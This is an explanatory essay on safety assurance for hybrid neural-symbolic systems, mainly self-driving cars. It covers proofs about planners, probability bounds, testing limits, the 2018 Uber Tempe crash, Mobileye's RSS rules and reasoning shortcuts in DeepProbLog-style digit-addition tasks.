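# Neural perception inside structured AI systems: does end-to-end assurance survive?

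## What a proof about the symbolic core promises, and where perception enters

Neurosymbolic AI systems, or hybrid systems, combine two kinds of program. One is a neural network, a function with up to billions of numerical weights, which engineers tune on examples because they cannot write the function by hand. The other works on explicit symbols or named quantities (rules, plans, probabilities), and a person can read it and sometimes prove theorems about it. The network usually comes first. It turns camera images, lidar returns (laser range measurements) or other raw data into a short description of the surroundings, and the symbolic part derives an action from that description.

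Much of the safety appeal of these systems comes from proofs. A proof that the reasoning part never chooses a dangerous action looks like a firmer basis for trust than any number of successful test drives, but the proof takes the neural network's description of the world as given.

In a simple example, a car's camera takes an image of the street, and a neural network, the perception module, outputs "pedestrian, 30 m". This output is the system's state estimate, its current description of its surroundings. A planner, the symbolic core, uses it to decide whether to brake or accelerate. Engineers have proved that the planner never drives the car into a reported pedestrian. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, draws knowledge-based systems the same way in his *Safe AI* lecture slides, with perception feeding a "current state estimate"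 that the reasoning works on.

Three more terms come from safety engineering. Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated bound. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a million demands as an example of a bound, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. A specification states exactly what a component must do, so that somebody can verify the component against it. The trusted base, as *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses the term, is the part of the system on which the safety claim depends, so anything outside it can fail without making the claim false.

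### A proof about a stop line

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a textbook-sized example of the kind of proof at issue. A car at position x approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. It can brake at a rate b and accelerate at a rate A, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. At the start, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that full braking would stop the car before the sign. From then on the controller may always brake, and it may accelerate only when

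2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The condition holds exactly when the car could accelerate at its maximum rate for one more interval and still have room to stop. The theorem is that x ≤ m at all later times, whatever choices the controller makes within these rules. Proof-checking software can confirm every step.

In an illustrative case, a pedestrian is standing still where the sign was. The car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 8 m/s², accelerates at 3 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second. The right-hand side is about 258. With the pedestrian at 30 m, the left-hand side is 480, so the car may accelerate. If the pedestrian is really 15 m away but the planner is given 30 m, it applies its rule correctly and permits acceleration. The car needs about 14.1 m to stop, so braking at once would have left about a metre to spare. After a tenth of a second of acceleration, the car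 is 13.5 m from the pedestrian and needs 14.6 m to stop.

The proof is correct, but m in the theorem stands for the true position, and the program used a different number. Fulton and colleagues make the same observation about their stop sign, whose position a real car has to work out from pixels because it isn't given as an input.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general pattern into a formula. Write m for the mathematical model (no longer the sign) and x for the material that engineers used at design time, such as training data. Write w for the real system and e for the environment in which it runs. Then

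(Ĝ holds of m and x) and (A holds of w, e, m and x) ⇒ (G holds of w and e).

Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, which is proved about a model, and G is the guarantee about the world. A is the assumption that lets us infer G from Ĝ. Without A, Ĝ is still true, but only as a statement about the model. In the street example, A includes the assumption that the reported distance is the real distance.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and runtime checking of physical systems. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Of the tags they assigned to assumptions, 53.8% concerned models and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions appeared less often beside safety guarantees than beside claims about feasibility or performance. These counts cover only what the papers state, and some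 of the 104 systems may have had no learned perception to make assumptions about. Even so, the survey supports the suspicion that the literature tends to leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about hybrid designs can now argue as follows.

1. The proof about the planner is conditional on a correct state estimate.
2. A neural network supplies the state estimate.
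3. The network has no full specification, because engineers use learning precisely where nobody can write one.
4. So the whole system has no guarantee stronger than the evidence for the network.

The first premise is a fact about the method. According to Fulton and colleagues, verification techniques for physical systems assume that a symbolic description of the world is available in advance. Models of ground robots, for instance, typically assume that the positions of all relevant obstacles are known, at least to within some error. The second premise is true by construction, and Jackson and colleagues explain what it implies for the trusted base. In the usual arrangement, a simple, verified safety controller can overrule a complicated one. But both controllers rely on a perception module outside them to convert raw sensor data into their inputs. The perception module is therefore in the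 trusted base, even if no one intended it to be.

The third premise needs more care. It is easy to require that the network output "pedestrian, 30 m" when there is a pedestrian 30 m ahead, but that is a requirement about the world. Verifying a program requires a statement about its inputs, which here are several million pixel values, and nobody can say which arrays of pixels are pictures of a pedestrian at 30 m. Jackson and colleagues point out that if somebody could, there would have been no reason to use machine learning. They add that automated proof tools cannot cope with the size of these networks or with the non-linear functions inside them.

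The premise concerns full specifications, but partial ones do exist. For example, one can require that a small rotation of the image not change the steering angle much, or that an object not vanish between one frame and the next. Fulton and colleagues think such conditions are easier to state once one knows what the controller will use the output for, but they concede that it is difficult to say what makes a vision system correct in general. A network could satisfy all these conditions and still place a pedestrian at twice the true distance in every frame. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar complaint about research on robustness, the property that small changes in the input do not flip the output. They argue that a safety case needs accurate perception, and a robust network can still be inaccurate.

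The proof still shows that the car does not hit the pedestrian if the estimate is right. The unconditional claim that the car does not hit pedestrians also needs a premise about the network. The argument therefore limits what anyone is entitled to claim about the car. It does not show that the car is dangerous, since the network may be excellent.

The proof is still useful because it reduces the vague task of showing that a network drives safely to the measurable one of showing that it estimates distances to within a set number of metres. If the planner subtracts 5 m from every distance it receives, the theorem holds as long as the network never overestimates by more than 5 m. The car has to drive somewhat slower to allow for this margin.

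### What the probabilities allow

Perception modules do make mistakes, so a realistic claim has to be about probabilities. Let E be the event that the perception error exceeds the tolerance that the proof allows. In the street example E covers an overestimate of more than 5 m, and it also covers missing the pedestrian altogether. Harm either comes with such an error or comes without one, so

P(harm) = P(E) · P(harm given E) + P(not E) · P(harm given not E).

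No probability is greater than one. Replacing P(harm given E) and P(not E) by one can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

P(harm) ≤ P(E) + P(harm given not E).

The first term comes from the perception module and the second from the symbolic core. If the core is perfect, the second term is zero and the bound for the whole system equals the perception term. Suppose the network exceeds its tolerance once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. With a planner that fails once in a million encounters, the bound is 101 failures in a million. Proving the planner flawless lowers it to 100 in a million, a reduction of about one per cent.

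The bound may be pessimistic because it counts every error beyond tolerance as a collision. Many such errors do no harm, for instance when the car was going to turn off anyway. An engineer could claim a lower figure by estimating P(harm given E), but that estimate would also have to be empirical, because the theorem covers only the cases where E did not happen.

The bound also makes the core look more reliable than it is, because the second term is zero only if the rest of the proof's assumptions hold. Fulton and colleagues list two besides the one about perception: that the designer knows what every agent on the road might do in each state, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. Wet tarmac makes the value of b wrong, and a pedestrian who is assumed to stand still may step forward.

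P(E) depends on the operating domain as well as the network. The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, light and traffic, that the claim covers. A value of P(E) measured on dry afternoons does not apply to snow at night, because the images are different. This difference is called distribution shift, and Li and colleagues use its absence as their example of an assumption that can turn out false once the system is running.

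### How far testing goes

If nobody can prove that P(E) is small, the alternative is to measure it. Measurement works well for moderate probabilities but badly for very small ones. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a given p with 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or very nearly 3/p. The strongest claim that n trials without a failure can support at that confidence is therefore that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand encounters without a failure support a rate below about 3 in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million such encounters.

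The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles can be enough for them.

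A decade ago 275 million miles seemed out of reach, but through June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had, by its own count, covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The rounded figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence of safety with respect to serious injuries, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about a planner. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The category combines deaths and serious injuries, and even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national average in 2013. The evidence is also specific to Waymo's operating domain. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to pre-mapped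 urban roads, and Waymo itself says that its cities get no appreciable snow. Waymo also bases its decision to release a version of the software on a separate safety case rather than on these numbers, and uses the mileage as a check afterwards.

Another difficulty with mileage is that the software changes. Jackson and colleagues observe that the statistical evidence lapses as soon as somebody alters the code. Strictly speaking, that is right, since the miles were trials of a different program. In practice, a small change to a good system probably leaves it good, but that is an engineering judgement about the change, and such judgements are hard to make about a network whose weights have all moved a little.

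How small the figure must be depends on what people will tolerate. In Russell and Woodson (2020), an interview for the Carnegie Council, Russell estimated it using the example of a taxi driver. A good driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds without a serious accident, which is "eight nines" of reliability per second. A driver with six nines would have a fatal accident about once a month. Russell thought that the public would demand nine nines and that one successful run was no evidence of that reliability. The standard in civil aviation is stricter still, at about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing for this directly would take around 115,000 years of operation, or over a century with a thousand copies running at once.

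Regulators still certify aircraft because testing is not the only evidence. Engineers examine the design and construction of the flight software closely enough to become confident that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the benefit. With no other information, n hours without failure give about even odds of another n hours without failure. Someone who is already 95% confident that the system has no faults can expect roughly another 10n. Engineers can build this kind of confidence in the symbolic core of a hybrid system. They cannot do so for the network at present, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to say that it has no faults, so the perception term in the bound must rest on test data alone. Those data are also imperfect, because each trial needs a true answer to compare with the network's output, and developers often have another AI system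 label their images.

### Well-founded AI and the neural front end

Russell calls the kind of system that would avoid all this "well-founded AI". In his slides, such a system "derives overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures". It builds on a formal language with a precise meaning, such as a probabilistic programming language (one in which a program is a probability model), and it runs on verified software. In a 2023 interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he explains in plainer terms that people can understand rigorously how a well-founded system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He contrasts this with the black-box deep learning that prevails today.

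Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, predicted that the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability, "with deep learning playing a crucial role in connecting to raw perceptual data". His example was Waymo's car. So he expected these systems to include neural networks, as the front end of a symbolic system, as in the street example.

Whether such a system counts as well-founded depends on whether a network can be a "well-defined component". In one sense it can, because "within 5 m, in daylight, on all but one encounter in 10,000" is a definite property, and the bound lets us derive a property of the whole car from it. The derived property will be modest, and its support will be statistical. Russell describes the aim of his research as "provably safe" in the Schmidt Sciences interview, which would be a strange name for such a property.

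Bloomfield and Rushby write that the strengths and weaknesses of symbolic AI and machine learning seem complementary, but that combining the two "does not assuage their assurance problems". Machine learning has the familiar problem that good behaviour on training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on new ones. Symbolic AI has a problem that advocates of proof tend to overlook. A theorem prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are somebody's description of the world, and perhaps nobody has validated them. In the expert systems of the 1980s, each rule could be reasonable by itself while the whole set was inconsistent or left cases out.

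Each approach adds its own term to the bound, which supports Bloomfield and Rushby on the main point. Combining the approaches still has some value, because engineers can at least see which term is large and work on it, which they cannot do with a single network from camera to steering wheel.

A defender of hybrid designs must therefore address the perception term, and attempts so far have taken four approaches. The first is to bound the error by finding a verifiable property of the network's output that is weaker than full correctness but strong enough for the proof about the core. The second is to accept that the error has no proven limit, measure it in a stated operating domain, and use the result to calculate a probability for the whole system. The third, more radical, is to take perception out of the trusted base by having something simpler check the network's evidence or guard against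 unsafe actions, so that its errors do no harm. The fourth is to replace the network's role by inferring the state of the world from an explicit model of how the world produces sensor data, as Russell has done with probabilistic programs.

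## The 2018 Tempe crash: driving rules applied to a wrong picture of the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. Firm braking would have stopped the car in about 30 m.

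The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs those seconds step by step. Uber's system was an unverified development version, but it had the same structure as the street example above. One stage turned sensor data into labelled objects, and a set of rules then worked out where the objects were going and whether to brake.

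### The last 5.6 seconds

The perception stage combined lidar, radar and camera data, tracked each object it found and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". By 2018 engineers normally trained neural networks for this kind of labelling, but the argument below applies to any classifier that is sometimes wrong.

The next stage predicted each object's path from its track, the record of where the sensors had already located it, and from a goal based on its label. For example, the software usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed it was standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the old track and began a new one.

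| Seconds before impact | Label | Stored track | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | first detection, with a speed estimate | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | none | standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none, because the label changed | standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | 0.3 seconds old | along the lane to the car's left |
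| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | lost at each switch | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none | standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | bicycle | 0.1 seconds old | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | none | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | none | along the car's own lane |

The woman was crossing from left to right, but the software discarded the evidence of that movement each time it relabelled her. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the track covered only a fraction of a second, and the software still predicted that she would follow the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software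 recognised an emergency for the first time.

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software started what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real. It did not warn the operator that this had begun. If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake up to its limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because the design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact.

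The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The one-second suppression of braking mattered a great deal. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when suppression began. Police measurements showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had acted instantly. One second later, the car was less than 4 m from her.

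### Bad labels and bad rules

The classifier never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and it kept switching between other labels for her. The switching was probably the more harmful mistake, but only because of the rule about tracks. The sensors had her position throughout. Based on the NTSB's road widths, she walked roughly 10 m between the first detection and the impact, at a brisk pace of about 1.7 m/s. A program that ignored labels and extended her past positions in a straight line would probably have predicted, seconds before the impact, that she would be in the car's lane.

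The other faults were also in the rules. Unknown objects do move, and people do cross roads away from crosswalks, but Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. Uber's staff had reason to know better, because the company trained its operators with motorised dummies that played jaywalking pedestrians. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, so the software's assumption was false in the operating domain where Uber was testing.

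The failures in the Tempe crash don't divide neatly into wrong labels caused by the network and everything else caused by the engineers.

The NTSB traces even the missing "pedestrian" label to the design, which did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it consistently labeled that person a pedestrian. Either a better classifier or better rules alone might therefore have saved her.

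Action suppression also originated in perception problems. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The rule compensated for these false alarms but made late detections more dangerous. In the earlier bound, it raised P(harm given E), the chance that a perception error ends in harm.

After the crash, Uber changed the rules so that the software kept an object's track when its label changed, treated jaywalking as a possible goal and braked in emergencies without waiting. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. The simulated software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Since this version improved both the labels and the rules, we cannot tell from the result whether either improvement alone would have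 been enough.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber in effect relied on the operator as its guard, the component that overrides unsafe actions, and had little protection against the operator's inattention.

### Rules that come with a proof

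Some of Uber's rules were mistaken, so an obvious remedy is to use rules that have been proved safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such a set, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because no rule can keep it out of every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway, for example, cannot stop them from hitting it.

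It formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others fail to give it. A driver should also take care where the view is limited and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

The first of these becomes a minimum following distance. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate by at most a_accel. After that it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The safe distance is

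d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can use as extra room.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

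The proof is by induction over time. A crash can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. At the moment it becomes unsafe, the rear car has just enough room to use its full response time, brake and stop behind the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows. The rear car keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next unsafe moment. When there are many cars, RSS calculates a limit for each pair, and the car follows the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules.

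The theorem depends on the chosen numbers, and its guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s². A designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but then the last term disappears and the required gap grows to 68 m, which is hard to keep in ordinary traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

### Wrong inputs to a correct rule

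Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at first assume, when discussing the planner, a state estimate that "faithfully represents the world around us". Suppose that in the example the true gap is 35 m but perception reports 50 m. The reported gap exceeds the 43 m minimum, so the rule is satisfied. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, leaving the rear car 60 m to stop. The rear car needs 68 m, so it hits the front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h), assuming it responds as soon as the front car brakes. With a constant error of 15 m, the reported gap would still look safe for another third of a second, and the impact would be harder.

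Errors in speed matter too. If perception reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, the formula gives 38 m, which is 5 m too little. As in the street example, a margin can cover either kind of error if the error has a known limit.

RSS computes a limit for each road user in the state estimate, so it sets no limit for a car that is missing from the estimate. The planner may accelerate towards that car, and a safety margin cannot help because there is no reported distance to add it to. The rules for limited visibility do not cover this case either. They require caution about places that the sensors cannot see, such as the space behind a parked van, but they count a car in plain view as visible even if the system fails to detect it.

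A perception error that is small by standard measures can greatly change what the planner should do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is on the roadside, 5 m to one side, the car doesn't need to brake hard. Confusing the two positions is an error of 3.3% of the distance, so a perception system that made this mistake would pass a test that accepts errors of 3.5%.

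They propose to judge an error by what it does to the planner's choice. Let s be the true state and ŝ the estimate. Let π(s) be the action that the planner picks in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the long-term value of action a in that state. Perception is good enough if

P[Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

This means that the action chosen from the estimate must be nearly as good in the real world as the action chosen from the true state, except with a small probability δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce this definition for ride comfort, but it also suits the Tempe crash well. The error that harmed planning was a predicted path one lane away from the woman's true path. Classifying her as a vehicle would have mattered much less if the predicted path had been right. The value of δ still has to be estimated from recorded driving.

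### RSS on Mill Avenue

With a correct state estimate, RSS would have prevented the crash. RSS may give cars priority on a road like this one, but once a pedestrian has entered the road at a safe distance, the car must brake and let her pass. On the numbers above, the car needed about 68 m to stop. The woman was already in the road when the car was 107 m away, and the car would have had to begin responding about three and a half seconds before the actual impact.

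The result is different with the estimate the car actually had. Three and a half seconds before impact, the labels were switching between a vehicle in the next lane and a stationary object outside the car's path. Neither gives RSS a reason to brake. RSS would first have required braking 1.5 seconds before impact, when perception placed the object partly in the car's lane about 28 m ahead. With a half-second response time and then the hardest braking the police measured, the car would have reached the pedestrian's position at about 7 m/s (16 mph). An impact at that speed is far less likely to kill than one at 39 mph, and the delay might have let her walk clear. A verified rule layer would thus have removed the second in which braking was suppressed, which would have helped considerably, but it would not have corrected the perception errors of the previous four seconds.

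Even this estimate is somewhat too favorable to RSS. Uber delayed braking because it did not trust its hazard detection, and a layer that brakes for every reported hazard also brakes for hazards that aren't there. If this made the ride intolerable, engineers would be tempted to put a delay in front of the verified layer too.

Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the factory system on 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show how well the system would have detected her that night. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves rely on independent, redundant sensing to deal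 with perception errors.

### Finding the fault

Like the Tempe crash, a later one involved a driving rule applied to a wrong description of the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 6 m. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise told the federal regulator that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a minor side collision but dangerous when a person is under the car.

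Faults of this kind are easy to miss when one team tests perception and another verifies the planner. The first team sees that the classifier's label keeps changing for a difficult object at night, which is unsurprising, and the second sees that the car steers around stationary objects, as it should. The fault was in the rule connecting the two components, which treated an object as stationary when its label kept changing.

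A specification can also exclude this kind of fault. It can require the tracking software to keep an object's measured movement when the object's label changes, and an engineer can check that without saying which pixels depict a pedestrian. The sceptic is right that nobody can write a full specification for the classifier, but much of what went wrong at Tempe happened outside it.

The best argument for a modular design from this crash is that investigators could see how the car had classified the woman, where it had predicted she would go and why it held back the brakes. Uber could then change the rules one by one. If a single network had turned sensor data directly into steering and braking, the investigators would have had recordings of the road and of the car's movements, with little in between that a person could interpret. They could still have replayed the scene with altered inputs,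 but they would have had to guess the reason for each response.

However, a readable interface helps only if someone examines it. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber changed the rule about tracks only after the woman's death.

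## Adding handwritten digits: wrong meanings and small changes to the image

Investigators of the Tempe crash could assume that the car's label "bicycle" referred to something the classifier had identified as a bicycle. We can't assume this for many neurosymbolic systems, because engineers train the network only on the whole system's final answers, without labels for the individual symbols. The symbols take on whatever meaning makes those answers correct.

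The standard test for such systems is adding handwritten digits. The system takes two images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, and outputs the sum of the digits. A neural network turns each image into a symbol from 0 to 9, and a short logic program adds the symbols. For images of a 3 and a 5, the training label is 8, and the individual digits are not labeled. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced the task in 2018 with DeepProbLog, a language that adds neural networks to probabilistic logic programs.

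This is attractive because answers are often cheaper to collect than symbols. A recording of a human driver shows when the driver stopped, but someone has to be paid to mark every pedestrian and traffic light in the video.

### From the network to the logic

The network gives a probability for each digit, and the logic program has to turn these into probabilities for each sum. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, set out how DeepProbLog does this. For addition, the rule is

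P(sum is y) = Σ P(first is a) · P(second is b), over all pairs with a + b = y.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.90 of being a 3 and 0.10 of being a 5, and the second image 0.85 of being a 5 and 0.15 of being a 3. The pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) both add up to 8, so P(sum is 8) = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. The sum is 6 with probability 0.135 and 10 with probability 0.085.

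Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labelled sum more probable. If the label is 8, raising the first image's probability of 3 helps in proportion to the second image's probability of 5, which is 0.85. Raising the first image's probability of 5 helps less, because the second image's probability of 3 is only 0.15. A single label for the pair strengthens the reading "3 and 5" much more than "5 and 3", and over many examples the network can learn to recognise digits that nobody has labelled. But the same mechanism strengthens any reading that is already more probable than the alternatives, if it gives the right sum.

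The formula takes a lot of computation when there are many symbols, because twenty-one yes-or-no symbols already have about two million combinations. DeepProbLog avoids listing them by compiling the logic once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is often far smaller than the list.

By construction, DeepProbLog gives probability zero to any answer that contradicts its logic. This guarantee is the equivalent of the proof about the planner. The output is always the sum of two symbols, even if those symbols don't match the digits in the images.

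### Right answers from wrong symbols

In the smallest example of what can go wrong, the images show two bits and the training label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True bits | Training label | Network's symbols | Exclusive-or of the symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
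| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All the answers are correct even though every symbol is wrong. The table covers all possible inputs, so more data of the same kind would not help.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning an assignment of symbols to inputs that differs from the true one but fits the training labels as well as any assignment can. Better training cannot remove a shortcut because it already has the best possible training score.

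They also show how to count shortcuts. Write g for the true symbols of an input, α(g) for the symbols that the network outputs, and β for the logic that turns symbols into an answer. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

One α that satisfies this is the correct one, and all the others are shortcuts. For the exclusive-or of three bits, each of the eight possible inputs can go to any of the four triples with the same answer. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 perfect fits, of which 65,535 are shortcuts. (The count assumes that an image fully determines its true symbols and that these fully determine the answer.)

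The formula also shows that shortcuts depend on four conditions. The logic β may give the same answer for different symbols. The training data may leave out combinations that would expose a wrong α. The network's architecture determines which α it can learn. The training objective here rewards only right answers.

Marconato and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts when they could learn the correct meanings. They trained models with DeepProbLog and with two other methods, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which penalise the network during training for contradicting the logic. For each method, they kept 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly. On three-bit exclusive-or, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic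 Tensor Networks models had learned one.

These networks could choose both symbols jointly, so one could read the pair "3 and 5" as "4 and 4". When the researchers forced each symbol to depend only on its own part of the input, the share fell to zero for all three methods and both tasks. For addition, this follows if the same network reads both images. Two zeros must add up to 0, so the network has to read 0 as 0. Then, because 0 + 1 = 1, it has to read 1 as 1, and so on up to 9. The exclusive-or result depends partly on the choice of three bits. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three reverses every answer, so a network that treats all bits alike cannot learn the swap, though it can with two bits, as the table shows.

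The argument for addition holds only if the training data contain the right pairs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only two, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Sixty ways of reading the four digits give the right sums (ten for the first pair times six for the second), and only one of them is correct.

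In a less extreme experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. They scored sums and digits by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and false detections. The three methods scored 85, 99 and 98 on sums, but all scored below 1 on digits.

### Pedestrians as red lights

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two alike, so a network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and the car will still stop every time. If engineers then reused the network in an autonomous ambulance, with an extra rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on during emergencies even with people in the road, because the network reports them as red lights.

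In terms of the bound on harm, the error E occurs at every pedestrian in both vehicles, but P(harm given E) is zero in the car and may be close to one in the ambulance. The network did not change. A sensible change to the symbolic core, perhaps with a proof that the new rules were consistent and safe, made a previously harmless perception fault deadly. This is awkward for modular designs, since one of the main reasons to build them is to be able to change one part without touching the others.

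In this example, an end-to-end proof might try to show that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian, but the verification tool has to take the meaning of "pedestrian" from the network's symbol. According to the 2026 introduction, a wrong meaning changes the property under test. If the pedestrian symbol never comes on, the tool can report success because there was no case to check. The system's explanations would also be wrong, because it would cite a red light when the car had stopped for a pedestrian.

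Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts are not a problem when the only aim is for answers to be accurate and comply with the rules. That holds as long as the task and the data stay the same. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* describes a network that classifies whether two objects have the same colour. It is first trained on only grey and red objects and learns the two symbols correctly. It is then trained on only green and blue objects, and it can get these right too by labelling them "grey" and "red". But if it does, it will wrongly match a red object with an object of whichever new colour shares its symbol.

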